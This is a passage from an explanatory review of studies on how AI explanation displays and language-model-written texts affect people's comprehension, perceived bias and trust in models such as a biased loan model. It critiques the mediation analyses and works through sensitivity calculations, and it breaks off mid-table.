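Most of the positive results come from studies in which participants rated their own understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, participants rated both their understanding and their trust higher when a chart of the AI's decision came with an explanation written by a language model.

| Study | Measure of understanding | Measure of trust | Result |
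|---|---|---|---|
| Atf and Lewis | None (explainability instead) | Varied across 90 studies | Positive, r = 0.196 |
| Rehman | Self-rating | Self-rating | Positive, r = 0.582 |
| *Can AI Help Explain AI?* | Self-rating | Self-rating | Both rose with written explanations |
| Branley-Bell and colleagues | Self-rating | Rating of trust in the diagnosis | Trust differed between displays, understanding did not |
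| Diprose and colleagues | Self-rating | Intention to follow the advice | Positive |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Scored questions | Questionnaire | Negative, r = −0.28 |

The table fits the idea that felt understanding goes with more trust and tested comprehension with less. Both could be true of the same people, because felt and tested comprehension correlated at only 0.33 in the loan study. Given that correlation, if tested comprehension correlates with trust at −0.28 in a group, the formula given earlier allows felt comprehension to correlate with trust as high as 0.81.

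However, a habit of giving high ratings cannot explain the negative correlation, and removing its effect with a scored test would not alone have made Rehman's correlation negative. Either the better-informed participants in the loan study had a reason to trust the model less, or something else, such as their education, made them both better at the questions and more sceptical.

Participants who took the scored test were judging a biased model, which could have given them a reason to distrust it. Rehman's participants judged systems they had chosen and mostly used often, and people tend to stop using systems they distrust. The studies therefore differ in model quality as well as in how they measured understanding, and a single negative result from a scored test cannot show which difference matters.

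*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025 and found mixed results on whether explainability affects trust. Twenty-four of the studies measured trust only through participants' own reports, and only seven recorded behaviour. There is therefore little evidence on whether the correlation between explainability and trust would change direction if researchers measured behaviour instead.

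Researchers could test whether the sign of the correlation between understanding and trust depends on how understanding is measured or on the quality of the model. Each participant would both rate their own understanding and take a scored test, with some judging a biased model and others a fair one. Test scores should correlate negatively with trust in both models if the measure is responsible, but the negative correlation should disappear or turn positive for the fair model if the bias is responsible.

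## When the model is biased: more comprehension, less trust

The negative correlation between comprehension and trust comes from *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, a study in which all participants judged the same unfair loan model. Kaufman and colleagues trained the model on census records of 48,842 people. The records contain no loans, so the researchers used income as a proxy for creditworthiness. By that measure, 31% of the men and 11% of the women would get a loan. The model had no fairness constraint and widened the gap, approving 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. It also approved 27% of people over 37, the median age, and 5.4% of those under 37.

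Participants worked through seven scenarios built from real entries in the census data. Three showed a man, three a woman, and one showed a man and a woman side by side who had the same age, education, occupation and weekly hours. The model approved one of the matched pair and refused the other, so anyone who compared the two could see that sex had made the difference, even without following the rest of the display.

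Each of the 438 participants took one of six surveys, which differed only in the display. The six displays came from five tools, because SHAP has two. Its waterfall plot stacks one arrow per feature, with the most important at the top. Its force plot puts the same contributions into a single horizontal bar, with those in favour of the loan on one side of the model's output and those against it on the other. Kaufman and colleagues used the same feature contributions and order of importance in every display, so they were comparing only how the explanations were drawn. Across this study and its follow-ups, about three quarters of participants were beginners in machine learning or had no knowledge of it.

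Most of the comprehension score comes from questions about the direction of each feature's influence on the model. Among people who saw LIME, these questions accounted for 27.8 of the average 41.2 points. The trust score is the sum of participants' ratings across all seven scenarios. For perceived bias, participants said whether the model included "potentially discriminating factors", was fair, used all the features it should, and avoided unnecessary ones, with each critical answer raising the score.

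### Six displays of one model

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |
| Ceteris-Paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |

The three scores use different scales, so only figures in the same column are comparable. All three scores differed significantly between displays. Comprehension averaged 39.0 for the four displays that state how much each feature counted, and 23.5 for Anchors and Ceteris-Paribus profiles, which leave readers to work that out. People who saw those two also perceived less bias and trusted the model more.

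Perceived bias falls and trust rises with each row down the table, but comprehension does not follow this order. The two SHAP plots contain the same information and people understood them about equally well, yet trust was 6.2 points lower with the force plot, which is half the range of trust scores in the table. With only about 73 people per display, that gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, changing how an explanation is drawn can make a model look more biased without improving people's understanding of it.

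### The path through perceived bias

Across all participants, comprehension and trust were negatively correlated (r = −0.28), with comprehension accounting for about 8% of the variation in trust. With a sample of this size, the true correlation probably lies between −0.36 and −0.19, so the link is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

Participants' ratings of their own comprehension had a correlation of only 0.33 with their comprehension test scores. This may be partly because one of the three self-rating questions was how likely they were to use the display to explain models to other people. Their answers to that question may depend more on how much they liked the display than on how well they understood it.

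Kaufman and colleagues then tested whether perceived bias could account for the negative link between comprehension and trust. They estimated that each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias. Among people with equal comprehension, each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Among people who perceived equal bias, each extra point of comprehension went with 0.05 *more* points of trust.

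Suppose one participant scores ten points higher than another on comprehension. She should also score 2.7 points higher on perceived bias (10 × 0.27), which goes with 6.3 points less trust (2.7 × 2.35). The direct path from comprehension to trust adds 0.5 points (10 × 0.05), so her trust should be about 5.8 points lower overall. If there were no direct path, chance would still produce an estimate at least as far from zero as 0.05 about half the time (p = 0.49).

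So among people who thought the model equally biased, those who understood it better trusted it about as much as the rest. This suggests that people trust the model less because of what they learn about it, for example that sex counted against women. The arithmetic alone can't establish this, because neither comprehension nor perceived bias was randomly assigned, so the same team ran three follow-up experiments to test it. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, had found only a few studies of the effects of perceived unfairness, although several of them examined its link with trust.

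If distrust depends on what people learn, they should keep trusting a biased model when its explanation hides the bias. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested such a case with a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. One group of participants saw a candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note on who had developed the model. Another group also saw the model's accuracy, charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All of this was true, but none of it showed how the model decided. The model's accuracy of 93.7% sounds high, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

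Average trust was 16.8 in the first group and 25.3 in the second. Twelve of the 28 people who saw the shorter explanation noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher share than among those who saw more. None of the study's 83 participants gave a fully correct account of the model. The extra material increased people's trust in a discriminatory model, but they still didn't understand how it discriminated.

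In the loan study, trust falls as comprehension rises even among people who saw the same display, so the two displays that people found hard to read don't fully explain the negative link. Trust falls by about 0.38 points per point of comprehension across the six averages in the table, and by 0.58 across all participants. The second figure combines differences between displays with differences between people who saw the same display, so trust must fall by more than 0.58 per point among people who saw the same one.

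### Expecting to get the loan

In 52% of cases, participants believed the model would lend to them, and in 34% they believed it would refuse them and be right to do so. The first belief went with 3.72 more points of trust per scenario, and the second with 1.54 more. Kaufman and colleagues group the two as "behavioural alignment", which went with much more trust (d = 1.26) and much less perceived bias (d = −0.98). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 1.26 means about 90% of the aligned judgements showed more trust than the average unaligned one. The correlation of −0.28 between comprehension and trust is equivalent to a d of about −0.58 between two groups of equal size, so alignment was more than twice as strongly related to trust as comprehension was.

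A personal stake can change how fair an algorithm seems. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 579 online workers that an algorithm had decided whether they earned a qualification for better-paid tasks, though the verdicts were random. Workers who "failed" rated the algorithm 1.03 points less fair on a seven-point scale than those who "passed". Some workers also saw that the algorithm made far more errors about certain groups, such as 10.7% for women against 2.6% for men. This lowered their ratings by only 0.40 points.

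People also favour models that benefit them when they choose where to invest. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) offered participants a hypothetical choice between a model with equal returns for men and women and a biased one with a higher average return. When the biased model favoured their own gender, 17% of men and 26% of women chose the fair model, compared with 50% of men and 69% of women when it favoured the other gender.

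Expected outcomes could therefore confound the link between comprehension and trust, but Kaufman and colleagues do not report whether aligned participants understood the model less. A d of 1.26 is equivalent to a correlation of at most about 0.53, so alignment would have to correlate with comprehension at about −0.53 to produce the whole correlation of −0.28 (0.53 × −0.53 = −0.28). That seems implausibly strong, though a weaker relationship could account for part of the link.

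The expectation might also be a *result* of comprehension. A woman who learns that the model penalizes women has good reason to expect an unjust refusal. Comprehension would then lower her trust partly through this expectation, and controlling for it would hide part of the effect. Participants who say that a refusal "would be the correct decision" are also already expressing confidence in the model, so some of the large difference in trust between aligned and unaligned judgements probably arises because the judgement is itself partly a measure of trust.

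### Perceived bias and trust may overlap

The questions about perceived bias have a similar problem, because they may partly measure the same opinion as the questions about trust. The coefficients and sums of squares that Kaufman and colleagues report imply a correlation of roughly −0.8 between perceived bias and trust. Perceived bias would then account for around 60% of the variation in trust, compared with 8% for comprehension.

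The wording of the questions makes this likely. The loan model does not use credit history, so someone who thinks lenders should consider it will disagree that the model uses all the features it should. That answer raises their perceived-bias score even if they have not thought about discrimination. The same objection will probably lower their rating of the model's accuracy, which counts towards trust.

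Other researchers have treated bias as part of trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, measured trust by asking 4,927 US adults whether a search result was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The answers tended to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when they do, was above 0.87). Fairness scales can also overlap with trust. One of the six statements that Wang and colleagues used to measure perceived fairness was that the process "will make mistakes".

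Such overlap can make mediation look more complete than it is. If the questions about bias measured only general distrust, comprehension would still predict the answers, and the answers would predict trust very well. Holding the answers constant would leave little variation in trust for comprehension to predict, so the direct path would be close to zero whatever people's real reason for distrust. The overlap could not have created the negative correlation between comprehension and trust, but it could exaggerate how much of that correlation depends on beliefs about fairness.

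When the question about fairness is narrower, however, perceived fairness can fall without a matching fall in trust. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to judge, with the help of a biased AI, whether borrowers would repay on time. Participants then rated whether the AI was fair across genders. When gender was one of the AI's inputs, those who saw how much each input counted rated it less fair than those who saw only its predictions. They were also less inclined to say it worked well, but their other trust ratings did not differ significantly.

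### Seeing sex among the inputs

Goyal and colleagues also tested an AI that used the applicant's university instead of gender. Some of the universities were women's colleges, so the AI could still discriminate. In both versions, participants saw the AI predict repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Explanations lowered perceived fairness when they named gender, but had no significant effect when they named a university. With explanations, participants in both versions accepted fewer women, so even those who recognized the bias followed it more.

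People may react to the word "sex" in a display more than to what the model does with it. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that seeing sex among the inputs may have primed participants to perceive bias. In a follow-up with a fairer model, some participants still considered it discriminatory because it included sex and age. Participants could also say yes to the question about "potentially discriminating factors" just by reading the list of inputs, without knowing how the model uses them.

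The words an explanation highlights can change how fair people think a model is, even when its recommendations stay the same. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked participants to judge whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Two models recommended the same answers, so their results were equally fair or unfair. One model's explanation highlighted gendered words and the other's highlighted words relevant to the job, and people rated the model with the gendered words as less fair. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a system's use of sensitive information is an unreliable sign of whether it is unfair.

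Even a false warning can lower trust. In another experiment by Gaba and colleagues, 38% of participants chose the fair investment model when the charts carried no warning, but only 25% chose it when a warning wrongly described it as unfair to a specific gender. The charts showed equal returns for men and women in both cases.

In the loan study, sex was an input in every survey, so its presence alone cannot explain why participants who understood more also perceived more bias. Differences in attention might explain it, because a careful reader is more likely both to notice sex among the inputs and to answer the comprehension questions correctly. That reader may object to any use of sex in lending and lose trust for that reason, without having learned how much sex affected the result or in which direction.

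The comprehension score cannot distinguish between these explanations because it adds up answers about all the features. A participant can earn most of the points by reading age, education, occupation and hours correctly while misjudging sex. Scoring the answers about sex separately would be a more direct test. If people lose trust because they learn that the model penalizes women, correct answers about sex should predict perceived bias much better than correct answers about weekly hours. If attentive readers simply object to seeing sex on the list, both should predict it about equally well.

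## Why a mediation analysis does not establish the cause

Kaufman and colleagues used a mediation analysis to trace the lower trust in their loan model to perceived bias. This method splits the effect of one variable on another into an indirect part, which passes through a mediator, and a direct part, which does not. The split is valid only under an assumption that researchers cannot test with their data, even when they assign explanations at random.

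### Adding text to a chart

For *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel recruited 128 people online in August 2026 and showed them seven charts, each explaining a different model. Among other things, the models predicted credit risk, demand for rental bikes, defects in circuit boards, and a person's job from a short biography. Everyone saw all seven charts twice, once with and once without a written explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. A random half saw the charts without the explanations first.

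For each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction. The researchers did not test comprehension, so the first rating measures only perceived comprehension. With the text, average perceived comprehension rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01.

Most people's ratings changed little. The median gain was 0.14 points for both understanding and trust, equivalent to raising one of the seven ratings by one point. About a quarter of participants felt they understood the models less well with the text, and a fifth trusted them less.

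### The two equations

Truss and colleagues wanted to know whether people trusted the models more because they felt they understood them better. For each participant, they averaged the ratings over the seven charts and subtracted the average without text from the average with it. Call the resulting change in perceived comprehension ΔM and the change in trust ΔY. Following the method that Montoya and Hayes set out in *Two-Condition Within-Participant Statistical Mediation Analysis*, they estimated two equations:

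ΔM = a + u

ΔY = c′ + b × ΔM + d × L + v

Here a is the average gain in perceived comprehension, and u is how far a participant's gain differs from that average. In the second equation, b is the extra trust that goes with each extra point of perceived comprehension, and c′ is the gain in trust expected from someone whose perceived comprehension did not change. L adjusts for whether a participant gave high or low comprehension ratings overall, but its coefficient d was only 0.02. v is everything else that changed a participant's trust.

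The estimates were a = 0.351, b = 0.682 and c′ = 0.016. The indirect effect is a × b, or 0.239 points of trust (95% confidence interval 0.115 to 0.380). Adding the direct effect, c′, gives the total gain of 0.255. The direct effect was indistinguishable from zero, and in this analysis perceived comprehension accounts for about 94% of the gain in trust.

The researchers had obtained a similar result in October 2025 with 63 other participants and texts by an older model, GPT-4o. Perceived comprehension rose by 0.433 and trust by 0.299. The indirect effect was 0.254 and the direct effect was 0.045. The similar results make it unlikely that the pattern was due to chance, but both samples answered the same questions about the same charts, so any bias in the method would affect both results.

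### What randomisation settles

The order was random, so practice and boredom should on average have affected the ratings with and without text equally. The text therefore caused the average gains in perceived comprehension and trust, provided that seeing one version of the charts did not change how people rated the other.

To avoid that problem, Truss and colleagues also compared the two halves of the sample on their first pass through the charts, before anyone had seen both versions. Perceived comprehension was 0.349 points higher with the text, almost the same as before. Trust was only 0.095 points higher, with a confidence interval from −0.126 to 0.315. If perceived comprehension affects trust as strongly as b suggests, the text should have raised trust by about 0.24 (0.349 × 0.682). The interval includes both this value and zero.

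Randomisation does not show whether b is a causal effect. The researchers decided who saw the text first, but not whose perceived comprehension would rise. The second equation's estimate of b is therefore correlational. It compares people whose perceived comprehension rose a lot with people whose comprehension rose little, and these groups may differ in other ways that affect trust.

### The assumption behind the path

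Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, set out an assumption under which a × b is a causal effect. They call it sequential ignorability. It is easiest to state for an experiment in which each person sees only one version. Let T be 1 for people who see the text and 0 for those who do not. M(t) is the perceived comprehension a person would report in condition t, and Y(t, m) is the trust she would report in condition t if her perceived comprehension were m. X stands for characteristics measured beforehand, such as education. The assumption has two parts:

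{Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X

Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same". The first line holds if who sees the text is unrelated to how people would respond to it, which random assignment guarantees. The second line requires that, among people with the same background who saw the same version, perceived comprehension is as good as random. If easily impressed people feel they understand more and also trust more, the second line is false, even if the text was properly randomised.

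The indirect effect is Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0)). To observe it for someone who has read the text, we would need to know how much she would trust the model if she had read the text but felt she understood only as much as she would have without reading it. Nobody can observe this, so researchers have to infer it from other people, and the second line permits that inference.

When everyone sees both versions, the assumption applies to changes in the ratings and is easier to satisfy. For example, a habit of giving high ratings cancels out when the researchers subtract one average from the other. But subtraction does not remove anything that makes a person's comprehension and trust ratings change together from one version to the other. *Selecting a Within- or Between-Subject Design for Mediation* likewise explains that designs in which each person sees one version need stricter assumptions about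 confounders, while those in which each person sees both need the assumption that seeing the first version does not affect responses to the second.

### How large the bias could be

Leaving out the small adjustment for L, the estimate of b is the covariance of ΔM and ΔY divided by the variance of ΔM. Substituting the second equation for ΔY gives

Cov(ΔM, ΔY) = b × Var(ΔM) + Cov(ΔM, v)

Because a is the same for everyone, ΔM varies only through u. We can therefore replace ΔM with u in the last term and in the variance. Dividing by the variance gives

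estimated b = true b + Cov(u, v) / Var(u)

This holds on average in large samples. If whatever makes a person's perceived comprehension higher than usual also raises her trust by another route, u and v are positively correlated and the estimate is too high.

We can work out how strong this correlation would have to be to produce the whole path. If the true b is zero, all the variation in ΔY is in v, so the correlation between u and v must equal the correlation between the two changes. Truss and colleagues report a standard error of 0.052 for b, so t = 0.682 / 0.052 = 13.1. With 128 people and three estimated coefficients, there are 125 degrees of freedom, and the correlation is

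r = t / √(t² + 125) = 13.1 / √297 ≈ 0.76

The standard deviations of the two changes, 0.748 and 0.660, give almost the same answer (0.682 × 0.748 / 0.660 = 0.77).

A weaker error correlation, ρ, would remove part of the path. Adapting a formula from Imai and colleagues to these changes gives

true b = 0.682 × [1 − (ρ / r) × √((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))]

| Error correlation ρ | True b | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
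|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |

An error correlation of 0.5 would halve the indirect effect. Every row fits the ratings equally well, so we cannot use them to determine which row is right. Imai and colleagues prove that, without the second part of their assumption, data from such a linear model are compatible with any error correlation between −1 and 1 and with an indirect effect of any size.

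The estimate of b could also be too low. Random noise in the comprehension ratings would shrink it, and so would a negative error correlation.

### Could two ratings share that much?

A correlation of 0.76 is high, but each person gave both ratings on the same page within seconds. Answers to different questions about one explanation were that closely related in Baer and colleagues' data, though they correlated the ratings themselves rather than changes in ratings.

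Suppose perceived comprehension has no effect on trust. Instead, the text changes each participant's general impression of the page, and both ratings reflect that impression plus some noise. Suppose also that the impression accounts for 94% of the variation in ΔM (the change in perceived comprehension) and 64% of the variation in ΔY (the change in trust), and that it changes trust about 73% as much as it changes perceived comprehension. The analysis will then still produce the study's results, with b = 0.68, an indirect effect of 0.24 and a direct effect of 0.02.

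The limits of the rating scale could also make the two changes correlate. Someone who gives every chart a 5 on both ratings without the text cannot go higher on either, while someone who gives 2s can rise on both. Participants who gave low ratings without the text gained the most. Subtraction was supposed to remove the effect of a habit of rating high, but that habit can still affect both changes by limiting how much the ratings can rise. Adjusting for L should correct some of this, but L covers only the comprehension ratings.

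Two other possible causes, the order of presentation and liking the text, look weaker. Participants who saw the charts alone first gained more perceived comprehension from the text (0.455 points) than those who started with the text (0.247), so order might have affected both perceived comprehension and trust. But order had little effect on the gain in trust, and based on the reported figures, it accounts for less than 1% of the covariance between the two changes. If liking the text had raised both ratings, participants who rated it most helpful should have gained most, but helpfulness ratings were almost unrelated to the gains in perceived comprehension (r = −0.01) and trust (r = 0.10).

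Perceived comprehension would have no effect on trust only if the comprehension rating measured little more than general impression, which seems unlikely. An error correlation of 0.3 or 0.5 is much more plausible and would leave a smaller but real effect. It is therefore much less certain that almost all of the gain in trust came through perceived comprehension than that some of it did.

### If trust comes first

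Trust could also affect perceived comprehension. Participants gave both ratings on the same page, so the timing cannot show which changed first.

Researchers can run the same method in reverse, with trust as the mediator. The reported standard deviations imply that each extra point of trust goes with about 0.88 extra points of perceived comprehension. Multiplying this by the average gain in trust (0.255) gives an indirect effect of about 0.22, out of a total gain in perceived comprehension of 0.35. An analyst who began with the opposite theory could report that trust explains nearly two thirds of that total gain.

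The original order leaves almost no direct effect, while the reverse leaves about 0.13. This difference does not establish that the original order is correct, because the example of the general impression also left almost no direct effect, even though neither rating influenced the other. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, point out that researchers who use mediation analysis have to assume the causal order, and that only evidence from outside the data can support that assumption.

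### What else the text did

The texts gave participants reasons to trust the models that had little to do with understanding them. Truss and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to end each text by explaining how the system helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about circuit boards said that inspectors who used the heatmaps found 93% of defects instead of 82%. A reader could find that reassuring without learning anything about how the model works.

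Truss and colleagues checked whether performance figures in the texts explained their results. Three of the seven texts contained such figures, two favourable and one unfavourable. Without those three texts, perceived comprehension still rose by 0.334 points and trust by 0.224, so the figures explain little of the gain in trust. They note that the remaining texts still had the same structure, fluency and framing. Fluent writing could raise perceived comprehension and trust separately, without one causing the other.

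Page times suggest that many participants did not read the text closely. The explanation of the circuit-board heatmap is about 200 words, which takes most adults more than half a minute to read. The median participant spent 14.8 seconds on that page, including time to give the ratings, compared with 16.0 seconds when there was no text. Yet this chart had the largest gain in perceived comprehension of all seven, at 0.53 points. Across the study, participants whose perceived comprehension rose more tended to spend slightly less extra time on the pages with text (r = −0.18).

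Participants who read quickly could have found the one sentence they needed, such as the explanation that yellow marks the areas that influenced the model most. But some may have felt better informed just because they saw an explanation that looked clear. In the earlier sample, the median page time rose from 21 to 41 seconds with the text, so participants in that sample probably read more of it.

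If fluency affects both ratings, it is a confounder that the text creates. Imai and colleagues warn that their sensitivity analysis covers only confounders that exist before the treatment, such as a participant's personality. Asking people how fluent the text was and adding their answers to the regression would not be enough, because estimating the indirect effect would then require a further assumption, such as that the text's direct effect on trust is the same at every level of perceived comprehension.

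### When comprehension was only measured

In the loan study, the treatment T is comprehension, which Kaufman and colleagues did not assign at random, so the first part of sequential ignorability is not guaranteed. Education, for example, might affect comprehension, perceived bias and trust.

Confounding could now affect the relationships between comprehension and perceived bias, between perceived bias and trust, and between comprehension and trust. The first is the most vulnerable because the reported estimates imply a correlation of only about 0.35 to 0.4, and a confounder that produced a correlation of that size would account for the whole link. To account for the link between perceived bias and trust, a confounder would need to produce a correlation of about −0.8, although overlap between the questions used to measure them could produce much of that correlation.

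Rehman's survey needs even more assumptions, because each of the four links in its chain might be confounded or run the other way. *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* similarly explains that researchers using observational studies must defend both parts of the assumption instead of only the second.

### Is mediation analysis still worth doing?

Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, argue that mediation analyses of non-experimental data are likely to be biased and that some threats remain even in experiments. They conclude that drawing inferences about mediators is much harder than psychologists tend to assume. Rohrer and colleagues (2022) blame the incentives in psychology, where journals expect every article to make some new claim about processes.

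One difficulty remains even if a and b are both correct averages. Imai and colleagues illustrate it with an invented population, adapted here to explanations. For 30% of people, an explanation raises comprehension by one point, which lowers their trust by one point. For 10%, the explanation is confusing and lowers comprehension by one point, which raises their trust by one point. The other 60% learn nothing from the explanation, though a one-point gain in comprehension would raise their trust by one point.

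On average, the explanation raises comprehension by 0.2 points (0.3 − 0.1), and each point of comprehension raises trust by 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4). The actual indirect effect is −0.2, rather than the 0.04 obtained by multiplying these averages, because the people who learn something then lose trust. Something similar could happen with a biased loan model if the people who learn most from the display also object most to what it shows.

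Imai and colleagues accept that the assumptions are strong and untestable, but they consider causal mechanisms too important to stop studying. They therefore report how badly the assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. In one experiment they reanalysed, a negative news story about a Hispanic immigrant made people more anxious and more opposed to immigration. The path through anxiety would disappear at an error correlation of 0.43. The path from perceived comprehension to trust would disappear at 0.76, so it looks robust by that standard.

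The comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because the required correlation matters only in relation to the correlation we would expect. Two ratings of the same page are more alike than anxiety and opinions about immigration, so they are more likely to rise and fall together even if neither affects the other.

The answer can also depend on the statistical model. Imai and colleagues (2010) reanalysed an experiment in which 136 students watched news reports that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of either free speech or public order. The public-order version made students less tolerant of the Klan, apparently by making public order seem more important. With linear equations, the error correlation had to reach −0.68 to remove this indirect effect. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high and low and dropped the linear equations, a violation of about 0.02, on a different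 scale from 0 to 1, was enough to leave the direction of the effect uncertain. The two scales are hard to compare, but Imai and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent robustness may have come from the linear equations rather than the data.

Sensitivity analysis makes a mediation result more informative. It narrows the claim that perceived comprehension explains the gain in trust to one that it explains at least some of the gain, unless the errors in the two ratings have a correlation of about 0.76. Readers can then judge whether a correlation that high is plausible. But no statistical method can recover information that the data do not contain, as Imai and colleagues acknowledge in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*. To learn more about the path from explanation to trust, researchers need experiments that change what people understand or believe about a model, as well as which explanation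 they see.

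## Experiments that change comprehension, fairness or perceived bias

Kaufman and colleagues followed up their loan study with three experiments to test whether comprehension and perceived bias affect trust or merely correlate with it. Each experiment compared two surveys of about 75 people each, which asked the original questions about seven loan decisions. The table gives the standardised differences they reported. A positive number means the score was higher with the change named on the left.

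| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing numbers on the display | 0.68 | 0.22 | −0.26 |
| Making the model fairer | −0.16 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| Redesigning the display to make the same model look less biased | −0.07 | −0.27 | 0.20 |

Whenever perceived bias changed, trust moved in the opposite direction. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* concludes that the relationship is causal. Whether that follows depends on what else differed between the surveys and whether 75 people are enough to measure effects this small.

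### Printing the numbers

Readers of Ceteris-Paribus profiles have to judge how much a feature mattered from the shape of its plot, and few did this well in the original study. For the experiment, Kaufman and colleagues kept the model and its decisions the same but added a small table that appeared when participants moved the mouse over a plot. In the example from the published version of *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, the table for age shows the applicant's value (55) and its contribution (+0.07).

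The average participant shown the numbers scored higher on comprehension than about 75% of those not shown them (d = 0.68). Perceived bias rose and trust fell, as expected from the original correlations. Because participants did not choose their display, differences in education or attentiveness are a less likely explanation for this result than for a correlation.

The researchers reused the scores of people who had seen Ceteris-Paribus profiles in the original study and recruited a new group to see the version with numbers. The two groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would have evened out, which makes the comparison weaker.

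The reused scores were also extreme, since Ceteris-Paribus profiles had the highest trust and the lowest perceived bias of the six original displays. Some of that was probably luck, so a new sample shown the same plots would tend to score closer to the average of the six displays. Trust would then appear to fall and perceived bias to rise even if the numbers had no effect.

We estimate from the p-values for the original six displays that chance produced roughly 40% of the variation between the displays' average trust scores and 30% of the variation in perceived bias. If so, this effect would make a new sample score about 0.1 standard deviations lower on trust and 0.1 higher on perceived bias, which is around 40% of the effects Kaufman and colleagues found. Chance could explain little of the gain in comprehension, because the original differences between displays were far too large to be mostly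 chance.

### Making the model fairer

For the next experiment, Kaufman and colleagues built a new display from the parts that had worked best, including LIME's probability bar and feature table and the SHAP force plot's single horizontal bar. One group used it to examine the original biased model and the other to examine a fairer one. The researchers trained the fairer model with the Seldonian algorithm, which lets developers set limits on a model's behaviour. They required demographic parity, meaning that approval rates could differ only slightly between men and women and between older and younger applicants.

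People trusted the fairer model more (d = 0.44). Greater accuracy can't explain this, because the fairer model was right slightly less often (79.0% against 81.4%). Comprehension was high and similar in both groups. The experiment is good evidence that people who can read a display respond to a real difference between models, at least when the difference is as large as this one.

The result is weaker evidence that women trusted the fairer model more *because* they perceived less bias. A fairer model makes different decisions, and in the original study participants trusted the model much more when they expected it to lend to them or agreed with an expected refusal (d = 1.26). If women saw the fairer model approve more women, they might have trusted it because they expected to get a loan. The surveys asked about these expectations, so the researchers could check whether they differed between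 the two models.

Trust rose more than the fall in perceived bias would predict, which gives some reason to check for other causes. In the original study, a difference of one standard deviation in perceived bias went with a difference of about 0.8 in trust. At that rate, a fall of 0.33 in perceived bias should have raised trust by 0.26, but it rose by 0.44. The remaining 0.18 could be chance, or it could come from expected loans or something else about the new model, which was a random forest instead of LightGBM.

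### Redesigning the display

The last experiment kept the biased model and its decisions, and changed only how the display presented them. To make the model look less biased, Kaufman and colleagues added Ceteris-Paribus plots that appeared when participants moved the mouse over a feature. To make it look more biased, they simplified the display, for example by removing the axes, which participants in the original study had not found especially useful. Perceived bias was 0.27 standard deviations lower with the added plots and trust was 0.20 higher. (The paper's introduction gives the effect on trust as −0.19, although it too describes an increase.)

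Because comprehension hardly changed, the result suggests that a lender could increase trust in a discriminatory model by redesigning its display, without helping customers understand the model better. Kaufman and colleagues go further and conclude that perceived bias directly affects trust. But they randomized at most the display, not how biased people thought the model was. The extra plots might have made the system look more thorough and so raised trust first, and that trust could then have led people to judge the system as fairer.

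Similarly, Correll and colleagues found that accurate but unhelpful information raised trust in their bar-exam model. Participants who saw all of it were also more satisfied with the explanation (34.2 points against 26.4 in the other groups) and agreed with the model more often (82.6% against 69.5%). Their ratings of its racial fairness differed significantly from those of the other groups, but their ratings of its gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not. With 83 participants, the study could have missed modest changes in those three ratings, but it shows that extra material can raise trust without a clear change in most beliefs about fairness.

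### The display as an instrument

The printed numbers changed comprehension from outside. Statisticians call such a nudge an instrument. If the numbers affect trust *only* by improving comprehension, we can divide their effect on trust by their effect on comprehension to find out how much comprehension affects trust:

−0.26 / 0.68 ≈ −0.38

A person whose comprehension rose by one standard deviation would then lose 0.38 standard deviations of trust. Kaufman and colleagues do not make this calculation. The result has the same sign as their original correlation of −0.28 and is somewhat larger, but it is very imprecise. With 75 people per group, the effect on trust has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.58 to 0.06. Dividing both ends by 0.68 gives a range from −0.85 to 0.09, which would be wider if it included error in the comprehension effect.

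The bigger problem is the word "only". Suppose the numbers also affect trust by another route, and call the size of that direct effect γ (gamma). The calculation then gives

−0.38 = true effect of comprehension + γ / 0.68

| Direct effect of the numbers on trust (γ) | True effect of comprehension on trust |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.53 |
| 0 | −0.38 |
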